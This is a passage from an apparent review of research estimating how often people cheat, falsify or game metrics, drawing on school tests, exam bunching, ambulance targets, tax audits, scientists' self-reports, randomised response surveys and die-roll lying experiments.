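| Odd answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers, no large gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

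In the most suspicious classes, reading scores fell by more than a year's progress within a month. Reduced effort on a retest that did not count would also have lowered scores in the comparison groups, but those scores barely moved. The 17 classes with large gains and ordinary answers show that large gains do not have to disappear on a retest.

The 21 classes in the second row had gained about as much as the average class. Jacob and Levitt think these teachers had taught their pupils very little and cheated to hide it. The original count required unusual score swings as well as odd answers, so it would probably have missed most of these classes, which is another reason to treat 4–5% as a minimum.

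Still, the retest confirmed the method only at the extreme end. The suspects came from the top few percent of almost 7,000 classes, so their falling scores cannot be used to estimate how many cheats there were in the whole city. A much larger random group would have made that estimate possible, but at a rate of 5%, 24 random classes would contain about one cheat. The retest also changed the economists' minds about their own measures. By far the best predictor of the fall in scores was pupils getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers predicted it rather poorly, although they look suspicious.

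District staff then investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls. The Chicago Maroon reported that six teachers lost their jobs and three principals were reprimanded. In the decade before, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test. If about 200 classrooms cheated in 2002, as in earlier years, the six dismissals amount to 3% of them, and an estimate based on personnel files would have been too low by a factor of about 30. The error would have been larger in other years, because 2002 was unusually strict.

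### Bunching just past a threshold

Falsification can leave a simpler trace where a rule depends on a single number. Exam scores, waiting times and profits usually spread out smoothly, so about as many pupils score 64 as 65. If the pass mark is 65 and some scores are falsified to reach it, researchers may find far too few scores just below the mark and far too many at or just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching. Researchers can calculate the rate of falsification directly from the size of the excess, but they can't identify who was responsible from it.

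To finish high school in New York State, pupils had to pass the Regents exams in five core subjects. The pass mark was 55 or 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma and the year a pupil started. For most of the 2000s, teachers at the pupil's own school graded the exams, including the essays. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.63 million core exams that pupils in New York City took between autumn 2003 and summer 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores, leaving out those near the pass marks, and compared the actual counts with it. There were fewer exams just below each pass mark than the curve predicted, and this shortfall roughly equalled the surplus at or just above the mark.

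They concluded that teachers had lifted about 93,000 exams over a pass mark, or 5.7% of all these exams. Most pupils scored well clear of both marks, so nobody had a reason to change their papers. Of the exams that would otherwise have fallen just short, teachers lifted 44%. This rate is nearly eight times the first because it covers only the exams that teachers were tempted to change. Field data seldom provide such a rate.

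Cheating on the scale that Jacob and Levitt could detect was limited to a small minority of Chicago classrooms, whereas inflating scores was normal practice in New York schools. Dee and colleagues found no sizeable group of schools there with a rate near zero. A school at the 10th percentile raised 24% of its near-miss scores to a pass, and a school at the 90th percentile raised 56%. The rate also depended on which teachers in a school were grading. Within a school, the American and world history exams, graded largely by the same people, had very similar rates, while other pairs of subjects often differed widely.

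Pressure on schools does not explain why teachers lifted these scores. In 2001 and 2002, before federal law and the city's own grading system held schools accountable for Regents results, teachers lifted 60% of near misses, compared with 42% afterwards. In an experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, teachers lifted 41%, compared with 44% in schools without the offer. Dee and colleagues think the teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. A simple reading of Campbell's law fits Chicago's weak classes better than it fits New York. But the stakes for New York's pupils were high throughout, and the teachers knew the pupils.

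Pupils whose scores teachers raised were about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that some of these pupils moved on without the groundwork they would have gained by retaking the course.

Bunching can have innocent causes. In New York, an obvious possible cause was a state rule that required schools to regrade mathematics and science exams first scored between 60 and 64. Graders make mistakes, so honest regrading would raise some scores to 65 or above. Pupils could not have aimed for that mark, because only graders saw the chart that converted raw points into final scores.

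Honest correction, however, should carry some papers well past the pass mark, but in mathematics and science almost all of the surplus sat exactly at 55 and 65. In English, one extra point on an essay typically added four points to the final score. Honest regrading would therefore have moved some papers from 60 to 64, still a fail, and partly refilled the gap at 64. That gap was, if anything, larger than at the scores just below it. The English and social studies exams also showed more bunching than mathematics and science, even though a second grading was compulsory only in mathematics and science. Dee and colleagues write in a footnote that teachers could be described as correcting errors, but only those that hurt the pupil, and that they stopped once the pupil passed.

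In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading near misses, and the bunching fell by about 80%. That drop alone could mean either that regrading had corrected honest mistakes or that teachers had used it to favour students. In 2012 the state had teachers from other schools grade the exams at central sites, and the bunching disappeared.

Whether raising a Regents score is falsification is partly a matter of judgement, since a teacher who gives an essay one more point may partly believe it deserves it. An ambulance's arrival time leaves less room for interpretation. From 2001, the government gave each ambulance service in England a rating of zero to three stars, and managers of badly rated services risked dismissal. One target was to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that some services managed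 only 40% before the ratings began. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the stars, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

If ambulance staff record arrival times honestly, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. Some services instead recorded a spike at eight minutes, followed by a sharp drop. An official inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, found evidence in a third of the services that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Crews very likely did hurry, and some of the improvement was probably real. But hurrying shortens journeys of every length, whereas the spike implies that calls had moved out of the single minute after the eight-minute target. The share of calls with false times could be far smaller than a third.

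Ambulance services could also improve their figures without altering recorded response times. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes.

Hospital emergency departments had a four-hour limit per patient, and waits peaked at four hours, though much less sharply. Many of those records may well be accurate. Hospitals brought in extra staff for the weeks when officials measured performance, and some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. So a peak at a target may come from real work, use of loopholes or false entries, and its shape alone does not always show how much each contributed.

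Company accounts are the most disputed case. In 1997 the accounting researchers David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev plotted the yearly profits of American listed companies, each divided by the company's market value. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30–44% of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit, and that 8–12% of companies heading for a small fall in profit had done so to report a rise. Managing earnings includes lawful choices, such as being optimistic about which customers will pay, so these are not rates of fraud.

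Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton objected in 2005 that the method could produce the gap at zero. Investors price loss-making companies differently from profitable ones, so dividing earnings by market value shifts the two groups by different amounts, and some companies drop out because their data are incomplete. Durtschi and Easton found no shortage of one-cent losses in plain earnings per share. Ten years later Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied that the gap remains when researchers properly account for the scaling and the missing companies. The 30–44% is close to New York's 44% but less secure, because nobody has been able to test whether the bunching goes away when someone else keeps the companies' books.

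### Checks against a second record

Patient surveys also provide a cruder check on the waiting times that English hospitals report. According to the official figures for 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw at least 90% of emergency patients within four hours. When inspectors surveyed patients, 69% said they had waited less than four hours. Bevan and Hood report that two years later the official figure had risen to 96% and the patients' figure to 77%. The increases suggest that waits got shorter, but the gap stayed at around 20 points. Patients misjudge time and may count from when they arrive rather than when they register, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to gaming.

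In 2002, auditors used hospitals' own files to spot-check waiting-list figures at 41 trusts. They found errors at 19 (46%), including three (7%) with evidence of deliberate misreporting. Some of the other 16 may have been careless in ways that improved their figures. Bevan and Hood also point out that nobody audited the figures systematically, and suggest that a suspicious reader could see this as deliberate, since ministers had good news to protect. They note that Soviet supervisors had sometimes knowingly allowed gaming by the factories they oversaw, because the same success figures made both look good.

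*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors while regulators and reporters were watching them closely. If those companies had been committing fraud about as often as others, any extra fraud discovered among them would normally have stayed hidden. By comparing the two groups, the economists concluded that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times. On that basis, around 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

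The calculation assumes that the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients uncovered everything. It cannot have, so the hidden share should be larger than calculated. The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest to begin with, which is plausible given how the firm ended, but Dyck and his co-authors argue from the companies' earlier records that they were not.

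Sometimes the second record is in the same document. Biologists publish photographs as evidence, such as images of bands on a gel that show whether a protein is present. If the same photograph appears under labels for two different experiments, at least one label is wrong. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik checked 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye, and in 2016 she and her colleagues Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported that 3.8% contained this kind of problem. In at least half of those, somebody had rotated, shifted or altered the image in a way that suggested intent. About 2% of the papers therefore contained duplication that appeared deliberate. This estimate leaves out researchers who invented numbers or borrowed a photograph from an unpublished experiment, because a reader of the paper would have nothing to notice.

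### How much the rate falls when others can check

Tax returns allow a direct comparison between reports of income that are easy to check and reports that are not. Employers and banks tell the tax office what they paid a person, so the office can quickly spot a false figure on that person's return. When customers pay a plumber in cash, only the plumber reports the income.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) describes an experiment that Henrik Kleven and four colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Officials audited a randomly chosen half of them thoroughly and without warning. People had left out about 0.3% of the income that somebody else also reported, and about 40% of the income that only they reported. Because somebody else also reports roughly 95% of Danish income, overall evasion was only about 2%. Either the 2% or the 40% alone would give a misleading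 picture of how honest Danes are.

The American pattern is similar. In its projection for the tax year 2022, the Internal Revenue Service estimated that people fail to report 1% of income such as wages, where the employer both reports the payment and withholds the tax. The share is 6% where there is substantial reporting but no withholding, 15% where there is some reporting, and 55% where there is little or none. (The American figures include an allowance for income that auditors failed to find, and the Danish ones do not, so 55% and 40% are not strictly comparable.)

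Part of this contrast may come from differences between the people rather than from the checking. Someone who wants to hide income may choose self-employment, and someone who keeps their own books makes more honest mistakes. Kleven's team also sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit. Those who received a letter declared more of the income that only they reported, but no more of the income that employers and banks had already reported. This suggests that checking matters, but the letters' effect was much smaller than the gap between 0.3% and 40%, so it does not prove that checking accounts for all of the gap.

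New York's exams are better evidence on this point because the opportunity to raise scores disappeared while the teachers, pupils and pass marks stayed much the same. The share of near misses raised to a pass fell from 44% to zero once strangers did the grading. This drop doesn't show that the teachers had become more honest.

In Chicago the differences were smaller. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Classes that mixed two grades were 65% less likely to involve cheating, presumably because the grades sat different tests and anyone changing answers in a hurry would have needed two sets of correct ones. Cheating was also rarer on the second mathematics section, which was in the middle of the answer sheet and so harder to alter quickly, though pupils did fairly well on that section anyway and teachers may have seen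 less need to cheat. These obstacles made false answers more trouble to produce but did not make them easy to detect.

Among the journals Bik examined, the *Journal of Cell Biology* had the lowest rate of duplicated images, 0.3% against 3.8% overall. Its editors had been screening images before publication since 2002. Screening deters people from submitting bad papers, but it also removes bad papers that are submitted, which lowers the published rate even if nobody's conduct changes. A journal known for strict screening may also attract more careful authors.

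A system trained on the final records copies the entries that remain after checking, which rarely include a false wage on a Danish tax return. But the unchecked fields on the same form, sometimes filled in by the same person, contain false entries at perhaps a hundred times the rate.

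## Surveys in which people admit to cheating

Audits and analyses of score patterns miss gaming that leaves nothing for them to compare, such as a scientist's decision to leave a failed experiment out of a paper. The people who did it usually know about it, so some researchers ask them in surveys. But those people also have the most reason to hide the truth.

The rate of cheating that people admit to in surveys should be lower than the true rate. Some respondents fear that their employer will find out, some are ashamed, and some have convinced themselves that they did nothing wrong. Some of the worst offenders probably never open the questionnaire. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) cites a survey of biomedical trainees in San Diego in which only 4.9% said they had modified results in the past, but 81% said they would be willing to cherry-pick, leave out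 or invent data to get a grant or a publication. People who say they are willing to do this may never do it, and trainees have had few chances to, but the gap is wide enough to make the 4.9% look doubtful.

### Randomised response and truth incentives

In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to reduce respondents' fear of exposure, now called randomised response. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin. Those who get tails say "yes" regardless, and those who get heads answer honestly. Nobody reading the answers can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or the result of tails, but the researcher can still estimate the rate for the whole group.

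Suppose 1,000 scientists take part and 40 of them (4%) have falsified data. About 500 get tails and say "yes". Of the 500 who get heads, about 20 have falsified data and also say "yes", which makes 520. The researcher sees only the 52% and calculates:

rate = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1 = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04

Someone who said "yes" has only a 1 in 13 chance of having falsified data (40 out of 520). This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, against about 1 point for a direct question that everybody answered honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 26 times as many people.

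The method also relies on innocent people giving an answer that makes them look guilty. If 30 innocent people who get tails are unwilling to say "yes", the count falls to 490 and the estimated rate is −2%. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau and co-authors, 2018) reports nine experiments in which worry about looking guilty produced estimates that were sometimes lower than those from direct questions, and sometimes negative. The problem disappeared when the conduct was something to be proud of.

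Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had 6,505 people play online dice games in which they could cheat, then compared what the players said about cheating with what they had done. Two common forms of randomised response produced as much misreporting as a direct question. A third form drew more admissions from cheats but also made some honest players look like cheats, so a higher estimate of cheating is not always more accurate.

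Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried a different approach in a survey of American psychologists, published in 2012. They promised every respondent a donation to charity, and told one group that its size would depend on how truthful their answers were. Prelec had devised a scoring rule for this purpose, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

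score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

If 20% admit to a practice and the typical prediction was 10%, "yes" scores ln 2 = 0.69 and "no" scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.12. The rule favours honesty because people who have done something tend to think it more common than others do. A psychologist who has dropped awkward data will expect the group to underestimate how many do so, and should therefore expect "yes" to score best. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

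The respondents got a link to the article describing the rule, but the rule was not explained to them, so the warning that lying would cost a charity money was presumably what influenced them. John and her co-authors conceded that they could not separate the effect of the incentive from that of the request to be truthful.

### What scientists admit

Fanelli's review covers surveys published between 1987 and 2008, most of them American. In seven of them, scientists answered questions about their own conduct. Response rates ranged from about 24% to 64%. Between 0.3% and 4.9% of respondents said they had at least once fabricated or falsified data, or altered results to improve the outcome. The pooled estimate is just under 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.5%.

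Admission rates depended on how the question was worded. The pooled estimate was 1.1% for questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". Scientists were more willing to say they had modified results to improve the outcome than to say they had reported something they knew to be untrue, so many of them evidently did not regard the improved data as false. Admission rates for milder practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling, averaged about 10% per question and reached 34%.

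John and her co-authors emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices. Of these, 2,155 (36%) responded, though a third of those did not finish the survey.

| Practice | Admitted without the truth incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant | 55.9% | 58.0% |
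| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Among respondents who finished the survey, over 90% in both groups admitted at least one practice. The incentive clearly raised admissions of stopping data collection early and of claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding. Admissions of falsification nearly tripled, but they came from a few dozen people at most, so the increase could be due to chance.

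The survey became famous for a higher figure, an estimate of 9% for falsification. John and her co-authors calculated it by combining the admissions with respondents' guesses about how many other psychologists had done each thing and how many of those would admit it. Most of the 9% comes from these guesses. A Dutch newspaper turned the estimate into a headline that one in ten psychologists falsifies research data.

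The largest of these surveys is Dutch. For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) sent 63,778 emails to researchers in every field at 22 universities and university hospitals, and 6,813 people completed the questionnaire. The response rate was 21% at the eight institutions where they could calculate it. They used randomised response for the two most serious questions, which covered the previous three years. They estimated that 4.3% had made up data or results, 4.2% had manipulated research materials, data or results, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two (interval 6.2% to 10.3%).

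The Dutch total of 8.3% is about four times Fanelli's pooled figure, even though it covers a shorter period. Better protection for respondents may explain the difference, but the evidence from dice games is a reason to be cautious about that explanation. The total is also what one would get if fabrication and falsification were unrelated (1 − 0.957 × 0.958 = 8.3%). That is odd, because someone who invents data is surely more likely than average to alter data too. In the American survey, people who admitted a rare practice had usually admitted the common ones as well. Confused or careless answers may account for part of the Dutch estimate.

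Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked directly about 11 milder practices, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and treated 5 or above as frequent. Just over half the respondents (51.3%) reported doing at least one frequently. The most common was not submitting sound studies with negative results for publication (17.5%), followed by saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%). The figure for selective citation was 14.0%. Other practices, such as poor note-taking and poor supervision of juniors, are closer to carelessness than to gaming, so the 51.3% is not a rate of metric gaming.

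Researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to report frequent questionable practices. The odds rose by 22% for each standard deviation increase in pressure. The survey found no clear link between that pressure and fabrication or falsification, which were less common among researchers who thought reviewers would catch bad practice. These are correlations, and the last could run the other way, since people who have cheated without being caught have good reason to think reviewers miss things.

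### Disputed questions, and "ever" against "often"

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) argued in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* that people who had done nothing wrong would answer "yes" to several of the American questions. A careful psychologist runs many side analyses and checks that no journal would print, and so has certainly left some measures unreported. Journals rarely publish studies that did not work, so hardly any honest researcher could deny having reported selectively. Collecting more data after a first look may be sensible if the effect turns out smaller than expected, and some statistical methods are designed for this. Respondents could explain their answers in a comment box, but the analysis counted every "yes" the same way.

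John and her co-authors had accepted part of this in their original paper. They did not regard every admission as an offence, and wrote that leaving out a measure could be appropriate if two measures of the same thing showed the same pattern and could not easily be combined. But some respondents defended plainly dubious practices, such as making a paper's story neater by dropping measures that contradicted the hypothesis. People who admitted a practice mostly called it defensible, while psychologists the researchers later asked about the same practices in general mostly did not.

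Fiedler and Schwarz objected, more damagingly, that the American survey measured how many people had ever used a practice, not how often they used it. They asked members of the German psychological association about the ten practices, and 1,138 of them (about 35%) took part. They tightened seven of the questions, and asked anyone who said "yes" in what percentage of their published findings they had done it. Some 47% said they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but this had happened in only 10% of findings across all respondents. For rounding down a p-value to make a result look significant, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across the ten practices, the share of people who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings in which it was used.

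They also said that fewer Germans than Americans admitted the practices. This is less convincing, because the two German admission rates just given are no lower than the rates Americans directly admitted (27–35% and 22–23%). They are lower only than the American estimates that include guesses about colleagues (54% and 39%). In *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017) translated the original questions and got rates similar to the American ones, with 88% admitting at least one practice.

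Whoever is right about the wording, John and her co-authors noted that their survey could not tell a habit from a single lapse. In a smaller survey of 133 conference-goers, they gave some people a frequency scale and asked the others to answer yes or no. On the frequency scale, 64% of the admissions were for "once or twice" and only 10% for "frequently". People given the scale also admitted to more practices, about 6 out of 25 on average, compared with fewer than 4 in the yes-or-no group, so some people who had done something once or twice must have been answering "no". Yes-or-no surveys therefore seem to understate how many scientists have ever used a questionable practice, but readers who treat the result as the share of studies affected overstate how often scientists use it. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) also distinguish widespread involvement from systematic use in *Is something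 rotten in the state of Denmark?*, their survey of 4,709 researchers in five countries.

The 10% is the more relevant figure for a model that learns from scientific papers. But it comes from people's own estimates of how often they misreported, and those estimates may well be too low.

### Students

In the early 1960s, the sociologist William Bowers surveyed more than 5,000 American students at 99 colleges about cheating, and Donald McCabe and colleagues surveyed students at nine of those colleges again in 1993. The share who admitted copying from someone else in an exam had doubled from 26% to 52%, while the share who admitted serious cheating on written work had barely changed (65% and 66%). Part of the rise in copying could be due to students being more willing to admit it. In McCabe's later surveys of about 70,000 undergraduates between 2002 and 2015, 39% admitted cheating on tests and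 62% on written work, which included copying a few sentences without citing the source.

Far fewer students admit to paying someone else to do their work. Philip Newton's 2018 review of 71 samples, covering 54,514 students, found an average of 3.5%. In samples from 2014 onwards, the average was 15.7%. Many researchers had surveyed whichever students were easiest to reach, so the increase may partly reflect who answered.

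Students can now use generative AI instead of paying someone to write their work. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, published a survey of 1,041 full-time undergraduates in February 2025. In it, 88% said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into what they handed in. Most of the 88% used it for tasks such as explaining concepts and summarising articles, which many courses allow. The 18% figure is a better measure of cheating, but it also includes some permitted use.

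### Finance executives

The chief financial officer of a listed company answers for a profit figure that investors compare with a target every quarter. In 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of 401 American financial executives, about a tenth of those they had approached. They asked the executives what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if it were about to miss its earnings target. About 80% said it would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only about 8% said it would change an accounting assumption.

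The executives admitted to distorted effort, and they described what their companies would do rather than what they had done. The question excluded fraud, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common falsification was. They also answered soon after the Enron scandal, when executives didn't want to be seen adjusting the books.

Ilia Dichev joined the same three researchers for a survey of 169 finance chiefs of listed companies, published in 2013. This time they asked about companies in general, since executives were unlikely to confess to misleading investors. The finance chiefs estimated that in any given period about 20% of companies use the discretion that accounting rules allow to misrepresent their performance, typically by about 10% of earnings per share. These figures are impressions, unlike the gap just below zero in companies' reported profits. The executives did not say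 whether their own companies were among the 20%, so the two surveys do not show how much more executives blame other companies than their own.

### What scientists report about colleagues

Surveys have asked scientists about their own misconduct and their colleagues'. In the 12 surveys that Fanelli pooled, 14% of respondents knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or altered data, seven times the share who admitted doing so themselves. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, a Dutch study, reports the range across three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021. Between 2% and 3% of researchers admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and 14–30% had observed it in colleagues. Between 10% and 13% admitted questionable practices, and 29–40% had observed them in colleagues.

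The gap between what people admit and what they report about colleagues can arise even if everyone answers honestly, because several people can know about the same case. Suppose 20 scientists in 1,000 have falsified data, and each is known to seven colleagues who know of no other case. Then 140 people, or 14%, will truthfully report a case, although only 2% have falsified data. One American survey limited this double counting by asking one researcher per department about the past three years, and only 5.2% had seen fabrication or falsification in their department. Observers may also be too quick to call something misconduct. In one study, 24% of the cases that respondents described did not meet the official American definition.

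Guesses about how common a practice is are even weaker evidence. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate the share of all hypothesis tests in which scientists used each of the ten practices. The students' estimates nearly matched the share of American psychologists who had ever used each practice, though that share should be much larger. The students seem to have judged how familiar each practice sounded, and John's respondents may have done the same when they made the guesses behind the 9%.

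### Admitted and officially detected rates

British universities proved almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in the academic year 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, according to figures *The Guardian* collected from them under freedom of information law. Partial figures for 2024–25 suggested a rate of about 7.5 per 1,000. In the think tank's survey that year, 180 students per 1,000 said they had put AI text directly into their work, 24 times the rate of proven cases.

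The real gap is probably smaller, because some of those students had permission, the survey was not limited to one year, and more than a quarter of the universities did not yet record AI misuse separately. But even if only one in four of the 180 had broken a rule, universities would have caught about one in six of those who did. Detection is hard. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written answers to their own university's psychology exams, markers failed to flag 94% of them.

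The gap is larger among scientists. Fanelli cites two counts of fraud confirmed by the American government, one case per 100,000 scientists and one per 10,000. The share of scientists who admit they fabricated, falsified or altered data is 2%, which is 200 to 2,000 times the confirmed rates. The periods may differ here too, since an admission can cover a whole career. If the official counts were yearly and a career lasted 20 years, the ratio would still be between 10 and 100.

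Most of those scientists had never faced an inspection. Between 1977 and 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration routinely audited the data of clinical researchers and judged 2% of them guilty of serious misconduct. That rate is close to what scientists admit in surveys and far above the rate of cases that reach the government through complaints, although the audits covered a different group and used the agency's own definition of misconduct.

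## Experiments on lying for gain and on loophole use

Experimenters can set up a situation in which people can earn money by lying, let them act, and work out from the totals how many lied, without anyone having to confess. They also know how often people had the chance to lie, which researchers who study schools or banks can rarely find out. But the sums are small, most participants are students, and everyone knows that a researcher will look at the results.

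### A private roll of a die

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich a six-sided die and asked them to roll it in private and type in the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions encouraged students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair. The experimenters stayed out of the room, and because of the extra rolls, they couldn't tell from the number left showing on the die whether a student had lied.

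This design makes it impossible to catch an individual liar. The experimenters can still estimate how many people lied, because they know what honest reports would look like. Take an invented version with a single winning face and 600 players. About 100 should roll that face and 500 should miss it. If 210 players (35%) claim to have won, about 110 of the 500 who missed must have lied:

share of losers who lied = (share claiming a win − chance of a win) ÷ (1 − chance of a win) = (0.35 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833 = 0.22

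More than half of the 210 claims are false, although nobody can say which ones. The calculation assumes that no winner reports a loss and that the group had average luck. With 600 players, luck could plausibly put the estimate anywhere from 19% to 25%. With 60 players, the range would be about 12% to 30%.

In the basic version of the experiment, 389 students took part for the first time. If all had been honest, each payoff should have made up about 16.7% of the reports.

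| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Students who reported the worthless 6 were almost certainly telling the truth. Honest students should have rolled each of the other five numbers just as often, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi put the honest share at up to 39% (6 × 6.4%). By the same calculation as in the invented example, at most 22% were willing to claim the full five francs whatever they rolled. The rest fit neither description. Students reported payoffs of four or five francs 29 percentage points more often than expected by chance, so at least 29% of all reports were probably false. About 61% of students lied when they rolled the worthless face and so had the most to gain.

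The surplus at four francs comes from partial lying, or claiming more than one is due but less than the maximum. Such lying is hard to explain if people simply weigh the money against a dislike of lying. Suppose some students are willing to exaggerate by up to three francs. Those whose roll paid nothing will claim three, but those who rolled a 3 will claim five, so reports of three francs cannot exceed one in six. The same reasoning applies to four.

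Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think instead that people disguise their lies. They asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported. On average, the newcomers expected 28% to claim five francs and 17% to claim four, so they expected claims of four to be no more common than honest rolls would make them. Some students may also have wanted to avoid looking greedy. When the experimenters removed the die and let 34 students choose a payoff, five took less than the maximum.

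Tripling the pay made no clear difference to how much students lied, and neither did letting them return the unclaimed coins in sealed envelopes so that nobody could link a report to a person. Making the money come from another participant also made no clear difference, but with only about 80 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experience mattered more, as the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77% among 111 students who took part again in a later session.

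### Average lying across hundreds of experiments

Researchers have since run versions of this task on bankers, children, prisoners, nuns and language models. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with 44,390 human participants in 47 countries. It put every result on a common scale, where 0 is what an honest group would earn on average and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, which means participants passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a game with a top prize of $1 and an average honest payout of 50 cents, that is equivalent to earning about 62 cents each.

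The Zurich students took a larger share of the possible gain, 41%. They claimed 3.52 francs on average, when honest reports would have averaged 2.50. The scale also doesn't measure how many people lied, because a few big lies and many small ones can give the same average.

Larger rewards hardly changed the average, although the most people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, paid different groups $1, $5, $20 or $50 for reporting a 5 and found no increase in lying as the prize grew. But a teacher's job or a company's licence to sell cars is worth far more than $50, so these experiments can't rule out an effect of stakes that large.

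The evidence on how practice affects lying is mixed. Abeler and colleagues found slightly less lying when people reported repeatedly, but the Zurich students lied more when they came back. This may be because many of the repeated reports in the synthesis came from a single session, while the Zurich students had time between sessions to think about the game or talk to others.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many refrain from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn with two possible outcomes, and the experimenters raised the chance of the better outcome from 10% to 60%. The estimated share of people who lied after a bad draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A lie earned the same amount of money as before, but claiming to have won no longer looked suspicious. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters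 could check it afterwards, and people exaggerated less. Of the many explanations the researchers tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest fit the results. People who game a metric for similar reasons should prefer false figures that look ordinary, which are hard to detect later.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) compared four kinds of task, covering about 44,000 choices. In sender-receiver games, one player advises another which of two options pays better, and can gain by giving false advice. In matrix tasks, people look for pairs of numbers that add up to ten and then report how many puzzles they solved. In die-roll and coin-flip tasks, people report a random result that only they can see, but a coin allows only two answers.

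| Task | Estimated share of people who lied | Share of the possible overstatement claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix puzzles | 48% | 17% |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% |

About as many people lied about puzzles as about dice, but they told smaller lies. In 91% of the matrix-puzzle experiments, nobody actually solved every puzzle, so a perfect score would have been hard to believe, whereas anyone can roll the best number on a die. Fewer people lied about coin tosses, possibly because someone tempted to exaggerate only a little has to choose between the truth and a complete lie.

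The 52% for dice is an upper bound because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and so were most tempted to lie. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. Students provided 63% of the observations.

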